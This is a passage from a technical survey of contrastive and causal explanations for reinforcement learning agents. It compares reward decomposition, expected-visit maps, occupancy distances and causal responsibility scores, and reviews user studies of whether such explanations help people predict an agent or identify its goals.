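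Their test case is a car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving. They trained a safe agent and then several others with an increasing weight on progress, and ran each comparison for 1,000 episodes:

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the safe agent | Counted as preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The agent with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, as the safe agent did. The other three sped up and merged in front. The filter's results therefore matched the agents' behavior. The filter also passed none of the roughly 2,000 to 3,000 disagreements between two agents trained on the same reward, and none of those between a trained agent and a poorly trained one.

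The three thresholds are set by hand, and the confidence measure depends on the scale of the rewards. The measure applies a softmax, which turns Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and takes the largest share. Multiplying every reward by ten would therefore make both agents look more confident without changing which actions are best. Comparing only the states after 10 steps could also miss earlier events, such as passing very close to the other car at step 4.

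The final explanation is that the safe agent prefers states with smaller x, y, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle. A driver would understand the lower speed but would need the other differences explained.

Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, produce explanations closer to a set of instructions. They compare a user's current policy with a proposed new one and look for diverging states, where the two policies usually take different actions that usually lead to different next states. A rule-based classifier groups these states into regions people can describe, such as a range of positions.

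The user also chooses which outcomes to report, and these need not be part of the reward. For each outcome, the program estimates the expected total under both policies and uses a confidence interval to report whether the new policy is better, worse or not clearly different. In a navigation task, the explanation lists three regions where the agent should change direction, along with the expected results, which are more reward but less time in the area where the user wants the agent to stay.

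The totals are not discounted, so for the delivery robot the ditch would count as 0.2 instead of 0.18.

Explanations of this kind become long when the policies differ in many places. Even in a toy problem with 11 states, the explanation has seven sentences, six of which describe the same trade-off from different starting points. Yao and colleagues therefore also search for new policies that are easy to explain. They maximise expected reward while limiting the expected number of times per run that the new policy departs from the current one. They do this with an optimisation program whose variables are state-action occupancies.

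Loosening the limit step by step produced every intermediate policy between the current one and the best one. Policy iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly improves a policy, found only some of these in the toy problem and only the best policy in the navigation task. The limit weights each departure by how often the agent encounters it, so a change in a rarely visited region uses up very little of the limit but adds as much to the explanation as any other change.

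A shorter contrast is not always easier to understand than a full description, because the reader has to keep the other policy in mind. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports a user study in which complete explanations generally worked better than contrastive ones of the same size or larger, and no worse than shorter contrastive ones.

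| Method | Foil | Output | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | A second policy that takes over at one state | The state with the largest impact, and the expected visits after it | Transition probabilities, rewards and a finite set of states |
| van der Waa and colleagues | A policy built from the user's question | Situations and outcomes that only one policy leads to | A model of the environment and a classifier for each concept |
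| Clifford and colleagues | The same agent with one action forbidden | The lengths and rewards of the alternative runs | Q-values, recorded runs and a simulator that can restart from any state |
| Gajcin and colleagues | Another trained agent | Features of the states where each agent prefers to end up | Both agents' Q-values, a simulator that can restart from any state, and thresholds |
| Yao and colleagues | A proposed replacement for the current policy | Regions where the action changes, and the effect on outcomes the user chose | A simulator or enough recorded data, and readable features |

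### Contrasts as a single number

Researchers often want to measure how different two policies are without explaining what the difference is. *AutoQD* (2025), a method for finding agents that behave in varied ways, relies on the fact that, under standard assumptions, two policies with the same state-action occupancies are the same policy, except perhaps in states they never reach. The distance between two policies' occupancies therefore measures how different their behaviours are.

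Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, use the Wasserstein distance. If we picture the occupancies as piles of sand, it is the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance moved. They use a known result that bounds the difference between two policies' expected rewards:

$$\left|J^{\pi}-J^{\pi'}\right|\le\frac{L_R}{1-\gamma}\,W_1(v_\pi,v_{\pi'})$$

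Here $J^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$, $v_\pi$ is the policy's occupancies scaled to sum to 1, $W_1$ is the distance, and $L_R$ is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance between two state-action pairs.

They compare successive versions of one agent's policy during training. To measure how roundabout the learning was, they add up the distances between each version and the next, then divide by the direct distance from the first to the last. They also calculate what share of the movement brought the agent closer to the optimal policy. They can estimate both figures from recorded runs, without knowing the transition probabilities.

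The distance has limits as an explanation for a user. Two policies that take equally good roads on opposite sides of a town would be far apart. The ditch is right beside the bridge, so a robot that slides into it hardly moves, although its reward falls to −20. $L_R$ would then be very large, and the bound would allow almost any difference in reward.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, leave the future out altogether. The name stands for Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning, and they define a behaviour measure as any function that takes a policy and returns a number. To ask why the robot takes the road rather than the bridge, we would use the difference between the probabilities of the two actions at the bay:

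$$m(\pi)=\pi(\text{road}\mid S)-\pi(\text{bridge}\mid S)$$

The foil here is another action, but it can also be another observation, as when someone asks why a car brakes near one cyclist but not near another. Calculating the measure requires only the policy and a set of chosen observations, without simulated runs. It is usually differentiable, so an engineer could trace a rise in the measure back to the training steps that caused it.

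Rachum and colleagues describe how to adapt three existing explanation methods but do not implement their own. One method searches for the smallest change to a policy that would lower the measure to a chosen level. The changed policy would be a natural foil for Lee's method, which could show where the agent would go if it gave up the behaviour.

They do give an example of behaviour to explain, that of an agent they trained to drive on a simulated four-lane highway. The agent first learned to slow down and keep to the right, and later to speed up and accept more collisions. Their collision measure is the average probability of a dangerous action over six hand-picked observations, in each of which that action led to a crash within two steps.

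They acknowledge that choosing the observations is difficult. Another policy might never meet these six situations, so its actions there could be nonsense and the measure would mean little. Weighting each observation by how often the policy reaches it, as Lee's impact does for states, would help. But the measure would then depend on which situations the policy reaches, and calculating it would usually require the simulated runs that Rachum and colleagues wanted to avoid.

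## What reward explanations and visit explanations each reveal and hide

A reward difference explanation (RDX) and a map of expected visits both account for the gap between two Q-values. When the delivery robot chooses the road instead of the bridge, that gap is 3.6. The table below splits it by both state and reward component. Each cell is the difference between the two routes' discounted occupancies of a state, multiplied by that component's reward in that state.

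| State | Delivery | Fuel | Damage | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| R2 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| B | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Depot | +0.9 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Ditch | 0 | 0 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| Column total | +0.9 | −0.9 | +3.6 | +3.6 |

The column totals are the RDX, and the row totals are the differences in expected visits weighted by reward. Regrouping the components would change the columns but not the row totals. From the column totals alone, an operator can tell that the robot is avoiding damage but not where the damage would happen. From the unweighted visits alone, the operator can tell that it is avoiding the ditch but not how much the ditch matters.

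Yau and colleagues proposed combining reward explanations with visit explanations, and their supplement comes close to doing so for Blackjack. The usual Blackjack states don't record who won, so they added four end states: going bust, and winning, drawing or losing after sticking. With these states, even the map for sticking shows how the agent expects the hand to end, which a map of card totals leaves out. Their comparisons of two actions have one panel for card totals and another for the rewards each action leads to. When the player holds 17 and the dealer shows a 9, the reward panel shows clearly greater expected losses from hitting than from sticking.

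### Treating states as reward components

Every row of the robot's table has one filled cell. In *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, Grimm and Singh call a split like this saturated, because no state divides its reward between two components. They also prove that if two learned components are independent enough, the policies that pursue them must differ to some extent in the states they visit. With a saturated split, the RDX is the weighted map with its rows grouped by type, so a map with labelled rows already contains it. But a parking charge of 2 at Depot would give Depot's row +0.9 for delivery and −0.18 for parking, and the total of +0.72 would hide the charge.

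Ruggeri and colleagues point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that splitting a Q-value by event is an ordinary reward decomposition with one component per event. Component $k$ equals the reward when event $k$ happens and 0 otherwise, and exactly one event must happen at each step. In their Taxi game, a successful move and a move blocked by traffic both give a reward of −1. A designer who splits the reward by type would probably put both into one bar for driving, whereas separate events show how much of the penalty comes from being blocked by traffic.

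A designer can therefore choose any grouping from a few broad reward types to a row for every state. Tsuchiya and colleagues fall between these extremes by learning one Q-value for each type of state, though Saulières notes that the user has to supply the types in advance. *VaDar* (2026) gives each subgoal of a task its own reward, which makes the successor features identical to the subgoals' Q-values. It then weights these values by which subgoals the agent has completed, so a reader would need the current weights as well as the values.

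### Where one explanation fails and the other does not

Suppose the robot can also take a lane whose two stretches, L1 and L2, use as much fuel as R1 and R2 and always lead to Depot. The lane is worth 6.2, like the road, and every entry of the RDX for the road over the lane is 0. The difference map has +1 for R1, +0.9 for R2, −1 for L1 and −0.9 for L2. This difference would matter to people who live on the lane. Yau and colleagues found a similar case in Taxi, where the maps of the best and second-best actions showed two distinct but equally good routes.

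The map does not explain why the robot took the road, though. The two routes are equally good for the robot, so the zeros in the RDX are correct, and it chose the road only because of how it breaks ties.

Maps of states can also miss differences that an RDX shows. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves that two policies can choose different actions and still have identical state occupancies, if those actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Suppose the robot could leave for R1 with its heater on, with an extra fuel penalty of 2. A map of states would look the same with the heater on or off, but the RDX would show a fuel difference of 2. Counting state-action pairs, as Yau and colleagues do, would also reveal the difference.

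Visits to states without rewards can also make the difference map misleading. If the road ran downhill and R1 and R2 used no fuel, the road would be worth 8.1, which is 5.5 more than the bridge. R1 and R2 would still have two of the three largest entries on the map, +1 and +0.9, but they would contribute nothing to the 5.5. The RDX would correctly divide the 5.5 into 0.9 for delivery, 1 for fuel and 3.6 for damage. The map alone cannot show which visits affect the value because expected visits are calculated without the reward, as *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) explains.

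States without rewards can still affect the value by delaying later rewards. A third free stretch of road would reduce Depot's occupancy from 0.81 to 0.729 and the delivery value from 8.1 to 7.29. The loss would appear in Depot's row, so a reader would have to notice the extra stretch on the map to find the cause.

An RDX can hide gains and losses of the same type that happen in different places, because it adds them together. The fuel entry of −0.9 combines 1.9 units of extra fuel used on the road with 1 unit saved on the bridge. If the bridge used 1.9 units, the fuel entry would be 0, although the robot would still use fuel on either route. An operator deciding where to put a charging point would need the separate rows.

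The choice between south and east in the Taxi game with fuel is a more serious example. The risk of running out of fuel lowers the value of each action by roughly 50 points, but the two losses nearly cancel when one value is subtracted from the other. A passenger who saw a tiny bar for running out of fuel might conclude that fuel was not a concern. Counting visits to a single "out of fuel" event would not help, because those counts would cancel too. Showing the values for both actions next to the difference would fix the problem.

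Both kinds of explanation sum over time, so different futures can look the same in either. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) includes an extreme example with a discount factor of about 0.618. One visit a step from now then has the same weight as a visit two steps from now plus another three steps from now, because 0.618 = 0.382 + 0.236. An agent that passes through X once and then Y twice therefore has the same occupancies as one that passes through Y once and then X twice. If the reward at X is random with a variance of 1, and the other rewards are fixed, the total has a variance of 0.38 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. Neither a map nor an RDX would show that the first future is riskier.

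### What each method needs and costs

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | Whose future it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | A reward split into named parts, and training with the split | One Q-value per component for each action | The agent's own estimate |
| Belief maps | A list of states, and training alongside the agent | One entry per state-action pair, for every Q-value | The agent's own estimate |
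| Embedded self-predictions | Named features, and training with them | One prediction per feature, and a second network | The agent's own estimate |
| Khan and colleagues | Transition probabilities and a known policy | One equation per state, or fewer if the states have structure | The real average outcome, if the model is right |
| *Temporal Policy Decomposition* | A finished policy, and recorded steps that include rejected actions | One estimate per outcome for each step ahead | A separate estimate of the real average outcome |
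| *TalkToAgent* | A simulator and the reward code | One simulated run per action | The most probable run in the simulator |

Reward decomposition usually adds the least to the size of a neural network. The Lunar Lander agent has four actions and eight reward components, so it needs 32 outputs instead of 4 if the components share the rest of the network. Belief maps can require many more weights. Based on the layer sizes that Yau and colleagues list, their Q-network for Cartpole has about 68,000 weights, and the network that learns its belief map has about 4 million. For Taxi, the figures are about 1 million and 3.9 million. They used only 162 states for Cartpole and 500 for Taxi.

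Towers and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown either Tsuchiya's or Yau's split by state to scale to complex environments, where people most need explanations. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, the successor representation also has to be approximated with deep networks in practice. Yau and colleagues suggest replacing states with a few concepts that people understand. In chess, for example, a program could learn to recognise pinned pieces, and the agent could then explain a move as leading to a pinned knight later. This would turn the belief map into a set of successor features with readable names.

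Someone still has to name the parts of an explanation. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that any single reward function fits the successor-feature formula if the only feature is the reward itself, with a weight of 1. That split is exact but only gives back the original Q-value, so exactness is a poor measure of how much an explanation reveals. In a reward split, the designer has often named the terms already. If not, a language model can sometimes name them, as in *TalkToAgent*.

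The need to retrain matters most to someone who already has a working agent. Ruggeri and colleagues' method can predict reward components for a finished policy without changing the agent. It produces the same kind of bars as a reward decomposition, but they show the rewards the policy will probably receive rather than the estimates the agent used to choose its action.

### The agent's estimate and the real outcome

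Yau and colleagues' Blackjack agent, badly trained on a small, fixed set of past experience, shows why the difference between expected and real outcomes matters. When the agent holds 7 and the dealer shows a 5, its belief map overestimates the chance of going bust after a hit, which explains why it sticks too early. Simulated hands would show only the real outcomes of a hit.

The consistency theorem does not cover maps learned by a neural network. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and then make unnecessary or harmful corrections.

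Showing the real outcome can also mislead, because a single run can differ from the average. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) gives an example in which an agent searches for a hidden target worth 500 and can also visit a known cell worth 3. The user proposes a fixed route that ignores anything the agent observes on the way. In the run shown, both the user's route and the optimal policy find the target, and the user's route earns more, so a user judging by that run alone would prefer the fixed route. But over all the places the target could be, the optimal policy finds it about twice as often. The explanation gives this frequency together with the target's much higher reward, so it uses both visits and rewards.

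None of these methods can explain the outcome of a single run, either. They can show why the robot chose the bridge, but if it then slides into the ditch, that slide is due to chance.

### Accurate explanations of wrong values

Yau and colleagues want to know which future states lead an agent to prefer an action. They do not aim to show which internal computations produced the Q-value, and a critic could object that none of these explanations does so.

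The gap matters when the values are wrong. The robot that learned only from trips without a slide off the bridge wrongly prefers the bridge. An exact RDX for this choice has +0.9 for delivery, +0.9 for fuel and 0 for damage, so the explanation is that the bridge is better for delivery and fuel and no worse for damage. This correctly describes the robot's reasons but is false about the bridge, and the belief map has the same fault.

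Both explanations at least narrow the search for the error. An engineer who knows that the bridge is icy will be suspicious of a damage entry of 0 or a map without the ditch, whereas a total of 8 gives no clue. The engineer needs this independent knowledge because the explanations don't show where they are wrong. They also don't show the cause of the error, which is the missing trips in the training data.

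There is a related objection even when the values are exact. The entries of an RDX add up to the gap between two Q-values, but a large entry need not be the one that could most easily have changed the decision. For the robot with correct values, the gap between the road and the bridge is

$$0.09\,g+0.9\,c-0.18\,d$$

where $g$ is the reward at Depot, $c$ is the reward for a stretch of driving and $d$ is the reward at Ditch. With the actual rewards of 10, −1 and −20, this is 0.9 − 0.9 + 3.6. Delivery and fuel have entries of equal size. Yet the robot would switch to the bridge if the fuel penalty rose above 5, whereas the reward for a delivery would have to become a penalty of more than 30. Damage has by far the largest entry, but a penalty of 0.01 for landing in the ditch would have been enough for the robot to choose the road.

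### Rewards, transitions and states as rival causes

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) build a framework on this kind of test in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*. They classify Khan's explanations and reward decomposition as heuristics that use only the reward and do not establish causes. Their own method first represents the calculation of a policy as a structural causal model, a set of variables linked by equations. In this model, the rewards and transition probabilities determine the values of states, and those values determine the action. A second, smaller model links the features of the current state to the action that a finished policy takes there.

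The framework can then look for causes among four types of variable: features of the current state, rewards, transition probabilities, and future states with their values. A variable is a cause of a decision if changing its value, perhaps along with the values of some other variables (the witness set), would change the decision, and changing the witness set alone would not.

The algorithm, MeanRESP, gives each cause a responsibility score, which is roughly

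$$\rho=\frac{\text{share of alternative values that change the decision}}{1+\text{number of witnesses}}$$

In one example, a robot must go left or right. Both goals on the left are worth 80. Going right leads to a goal worth 70 with probability 0.99 and to one worth 100 with probability 0.01. Going right would be better if the probability of reaching the goal worth 100 were above one third. About two thirds of the possible probabilities would therefore change the decision, so the score is 0.66.

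In another example, they explain one decision to go left in several ways. The four goals are worth 80, −50, −40 and 100.

| Type of variable | Causes of going left |
|---|---|
| Rewards | The reward at goal 3 (0.55) and at goal 1 (0.30) |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of each outcome on the right (0.66) and on the left (0.56) |
| Future states | The paths to goal 1, although the most likely outcome leads to goal 2 |

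The rewards at goals 2 and 4 are not causes, because changing either one alone within the allowed range of −100 to 100 would not alter the decision. When the researchers changed the reward for a repair from −1 to 2, the reward at goal 1 also stopped being a cause, because the robot had learned to collect the repair reward forever and would never reach goal 1. A designer could use this result to spot a badly specified reward.

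Applying the same test to the delivery robot gives a different ranking from the RDX, and the ranking depends on the range of rewards that the test allows:

| Reward | RDX entry | Robot takes the bridge if the reward is | Score, range −100 to 100 | Score, range −20 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | +3.6 | above 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Fuel, per stretch | −0.9 | below −5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Delivery | +0.9 | below −30 | 0.35 | 0 without witnesses |

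Damage ranks first with the wider range and fuel with the narrower one, even though fuel counts against the road. The score therefore measures how easily a variable could have changed the decision, which is useful to someone who can adjust that variable. Unlike an RDX, it does not show whether the variable was a reason for or against the choice. Someone also has to choose the range, as someone has to choose the components of an RDX.

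The framework can reveal more than an RDX when the agent plans with a wrong model. Suppose a planner assumes that the robot never slides off the bridge. If the chance of sliding were $p$, the bridge would be worth 8 − 27$p$, and the planner would prefer the road whenever $p$ was above 0.067. The assumed probability of 0 is therefore a cause of the decision, with a score of 0.93, and an operator who saw this would know which assumption to check. The reward at Ditch would have no witnesses and a score of 0, because changing the penalty has no effect on a planner that assumes the robot never ends up there.

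This advantage depends on an explicit model. Nashed and colleagues say that questions about other possible rewards or transitions do not work for a neural network policy, because the network's model of the world is not in a form people can interpret. For such an agent, the framework can test only changes to the current state. If the agent had been a Q-network, the framework would not have found its false belief about the ditch.

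Exact scores also become impractical to compute as the number of variables grows, because the algorithm has to go through combinations of them. Sampling combinations at random is much faster and never includes a variable that isn't a cause, but it can miss one that is. The chance of missing a cause with score ρ after $n$ samples is at most $(1-\rho)^n$, which is about 3% for a score of 0.3 and 10 samples. Different definitions of a cause also give somewhat different lists. Across four test environments, the researchers estimate that the top causes differed by 10 to 20% on average between two versions of their definition and a method based on Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among its inputs.

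The scores rank variables of the same type, but they are hard to compare across types because a range of probabilities and a range of rewards have no common scale. Nashed and colleagues see no clear way to decide from first principles which type an explanation should use, so they asked people which they preferred.

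## Do these explanations help people?

Nashed and colleagues asked people which explanations they preferred, but people may prefer an explanation that teaches them little. Other researchers have tested whether people who see an explanation can describe how an agent works, predict its next action, or identify which rewards most influence its behavior.

### Students' opinions of course advice

The earliest of these studies relied on opinions. Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students five course recommendations each, for five different situations. For three of the recommendations, the students saw the program's explanation, which states how often the recommended courses lead to states with high rewards. Human advisers had written the explanations for the other two. The students then answered questions about each of the program's explanations, giving 111 answers per question:

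| Student's answer | Number of cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the explanation without further information | 65 | 59% |
| Believed the explanation was accurate | 84 | 76% |
| Learned something that helped with the decision | 79 | 71% |
| Wanted information beyond the explanation | 77 | 69% |

The students who wanted more were mostly dissatisfied with the model. They wanted the system to consider their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of each course.

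Students at first disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of these. Khan and colleagues treat this as evidence in favour of the explanations. But the number of changed minds measures persuasion, and a student whose interests the model ignored may have been right to disagree.

The researchers also asked the students to compare the program's explanations with the advisers'. Having both was most convincing to 21 of the 37, while 12 chose the advisers' alone and 4 chose the program's.

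Every recommendation in the study came with an explanation, and the program and the advisers explained different situations, so the results cannot show how much the explanations helped. Khan and colleagues report the same percentages for the same 37 students in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, so the two papers count as one study.

### Describing and predicting an agent

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested what four groups of people understood when shown saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Reward bars show the component Q-values of each action. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none was a computer science major or had taken an AI course.

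The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects and must attack one of them. It gains points by damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. The agent learned six reward components with the Sarsa rule. Each participant worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions mainly on whether they included four basic ideas, each worth 25%, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score.

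Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer report of the same experiment, gives enough detail to calculate the gap, which is about 23 points on a scale where the four basic ideas are worth 100, or three quarters of a standard deviation. The difference between everyone who saw bars and everyone who did not is about 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.012). For saliency maps the difference is about 0.31 (p = 0.086), which could more easily be chance.

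The descriptions also differed in content. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen bars, as had all 8 who noticed a flaw in its values. About half of the participants saw bars, so about half of each group should have seen them if the bars made no difference. The researchers also point to two smaller differences. Of the 13 people who mentioned that the agent considers its future score, 9 had seen bars, and of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to dying, 10 had seen saliency maps. Each is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven.

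The flaw, which the researchers call paranoia, was that the agent expected large losses from damaging its allies even when it attacked an enemy. This happened because the agent had attacked allies at random during training, and Sarsa included those attacks in its values. Juozapaitis and colleagues had warned about this problem. Here, people without any AI training found it by reading the bars, but only about one in eight of those who saw the bars did so.

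The explanations did not make people consistently better at predicting the agent's actions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen. At another decision, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong.

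The bars seemed to help at the three decisions that involved an enemy tank, where the two groups with bars predicted best. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, and anyone reading the bars could have noticed that none of its six reward components was for enemy tanks. Even so, at two of these decisions no group did better than guessing.

People who saw bars also reported more mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire than people who saw only saliency maps, by about 0.54 standard deviations. The group with both explanations hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

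This experiment used one agent in one small game, and 97 of the 124 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers assigned explanations to whole sessions of up to six people but analysed the data as if they had assigned them to each participant separately, so the p-values may be somewhat too low.

### Naming an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues asked people what an agent prefers, a question that suits reward bars better. They trained agents on the same task with different rewards. One driving agent, for example, earned most for speed, and another for keeping to the right-hand lane. In the driving study, 127 people judged four agents, and in the Pac-Man study, 159 people judged three. For each pair of rewards, participants chose which one the agent prioritised or answered that it was indifferent, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

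Each participant saw the agent in a few states, eight for driving and five for Pac-Man. For some groups, the researchers chose the states with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks those where the Q-values of the available actions differ most. For the others, they drew states at random from recorded runs. For each selection method, one group saw short videos around the states, and another saw still images with reward bars.

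In both games, people who saw bars identified the agents' preferences more accurately than people who did not. The p-values for these group comparisons were between 0.014 and 0.018 in driving and below 0.001 in Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS improved overall accuracy only in Pac-Man, and only for people who did not see bars.

The differences were large for some comparisons between rewards of similar value. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 55% of people judged this preference correctly, compared with 44% with bars and random states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with random states alone. But for a Pac-Man agent that valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pills, the best group was right just 31% of the time, no better than guessing.

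The agents learned by HRA's rule, so the bars did not predict the rewards the agents would collect. The bars could still help people see the agents' priorities, because a reward with a larger weight usually produces a larger bar. The researchers acknowledge that their task may have favored reward decomposition. In Pac-Man, they also judged each agent's preferences from its Q-values and actions over several games, so the correct answers came partly from the same numbers that some participants saw as bars.

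*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) combined reward bars with a view of what happens next. Its method, COViz, shows the outcome of the agent's chosen action beside the outcome of another action. At each state of a simulated run, the program makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its usual policy for the rest of a seven-step run, and saves the result. The program then returns to the original state and continues with the agent's preferred action. In the video, the real car drives on while a red rectangle shows where it would have gone after the second-best action.

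COViz creates such a pair for every state, so a summary of the agent has to select a few of them. For each state $s_i$, the program computes

$$I(s_i)=\left|V(s^{p}_{i+k})-V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

where $V$ is the agent's estimate of a state's value, and $s^{p}_{i+k}$ and $s^{q}_{i+k}$ are the states it reaches $k$ steps after the preferred and the alternative action. The states with the largest scores go into the summary. The researchers had also tried choosing states by the gap between Q-values, but in those states the car usually returned to its original path, which made the two futures nearly identical. The same thing happened in Seaquest when the agent waited before firing.

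The score depends only on the last state of each path, so it suits driving, which has no fixed end, better than some other tasks. Both of the delivery robot's routes would be over after seven steps, with no future reward left, so the score at the loading bay would be 0 even if one path had ended in the ditch. A single simulated path over the bridge would also avoid the ditch four times out of five.

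The researchers tested COViz with three driving agents and four scenarios for each. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation for all the agents. In the second, each of 49 people saw a different type of explanation for each agent.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary without further explanation | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
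| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination beat both COViz and the bars in both studies (p < 0.001), while the difference between COViz and the bars was not significant. Based on the first study's test results, a randomly chosen person who saw the combination would score better than one who saw only bars about 76% of the time, and better than one who saw only COViz about 81% of the time, counting ties as half.

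The paper calls scores of 42% and 45% better than random, but it describes the task as a choice between two rewards, where guessing would score 50%. The claim would make sense if participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, as in Septon's studies.

Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so they may have done better with it because of practice. The study's statistical test was also meant for separate groups, although the same people tried all three explanations. The first study had neither problem and found nearly the same gap, so the combination's advantage is fairly convincing for these agents. All three agents drove on the same simulated highway, so the advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

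### Contrasts that people have to remember

Reward bars for two actions and COViz both show the viewer the alternative. Narayanan and colleagues tested contrastive explanations that require people to remember the alternative. In their experiment, an agent called Bob moved through a 20-by-20 maze, and participants predicted his next move from a given square. A complete explanation is a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A contrastive explanation is a similar tree, but it ends in "same as Alice" wherever Bob would make the same move as another player, Alice. Participants had to memorise Alice's rule, which was to move up in the lower half of the maze, move down in the upper half, and stay put if something blocked the way.

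The researchers compared small trees, with 4 or 5 endpoints, and large ones, with 9 or 10. Each of the 51 participants answered eight questions, one with each type of explanation for every combination of sizes. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and therefore used response time as the main measure.

| Size of the trees | Correct, complete | Correct, contrastive | Faster explanation |
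|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | Complete |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference |
| Both large | 90% | 80% | Complete |

No difference in accuracy was significant. People were faster with complete trees, by about 0.45 standard deviations of the paired differences when only the contrastive tree was large and by about 0.6 when both trees were large. (For two large trees, the paper's text gives a p-value of 0.007 and its table gives 0.00007. The table's value fits the test statistic.) People also found the complete trees easier whenever those trees were small.

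The contrastive trees never did significantly better than the complete ones. Even in the comparison most favorable to them, a small contrastive tree against a large complete one, response times were about the same. The researchers think contrastive trees might outperform complete trees much larger than the ones they tested, which had to fit on a screen.

The results may not apply to everyone, because the researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions. They are also weak evidence on whether people should see the values of two actions side by side, because a side-by-side display removes the need to memorise the alternative. Bob's policies came from randomly generated rules, not from training, so the trees could show where Bob and Alice differ but not what either would gain.

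### Identifying an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to infer an agent's overall goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost reward for every step it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life quickly. Each of 100 participants saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose among the four goals, answering four questions for each type of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

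| Explanation | Correct | Ease of identifying the goal (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The reward forecasts came from Temporal Reward Decomposition, which splits a Q-value by time. With these forecasts, people were right 50.5% of the time about the agent whose goal was to lose a life, but averaged only about 30% for the other three goals. The researchers explain that this agent was easier to identify because it was the only one with negative rewards. To tell the others apart, people had to work out which goal would produce rewards of the size and frequency in the forecast, and few managed it.

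Only the video explanations led to accuracy clearly above guessing for every goal, ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts. This suggests people can learn a lot from seeing where an agent goes. But each participant answered only four questions per method, and some said the survey or the explanations confused them. The researchers would add attention checks if they ran the study again.

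The study did not include reward decomposition, which would have been hard to test fairly because bars labelled "dots" and "ghosts" would come close to naming the goal.

### Satisfaction and performance

In the goal study, people's ratings were a poor guide to how much an explanation had helped them. They rated the sentence about the next action above the reward forecast for both ease and understanding, although they identified fewer goals with it. Of the 48 answers that people gave with the highest confidence after reading such a sentence, only 21% were correct. The videos were an exception, since accuracy with them rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones. (Very unconfident answers did even better, but there were only five of them.)

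Amitai and colleagues found a similar mismatch. In their first study, people who saw only a summary reported the highest satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, although they answered the fewest questions correctly. The differences in satisfaction were not significant, even though accuracy differed twofold. In the second study, people did best with the combination of COViz and reward bars, but 26 of the 49 ranked it last, and one participant called it "too confusing". Twenty-eight ranked COViz alone first, although it led to the lowest accuracy.

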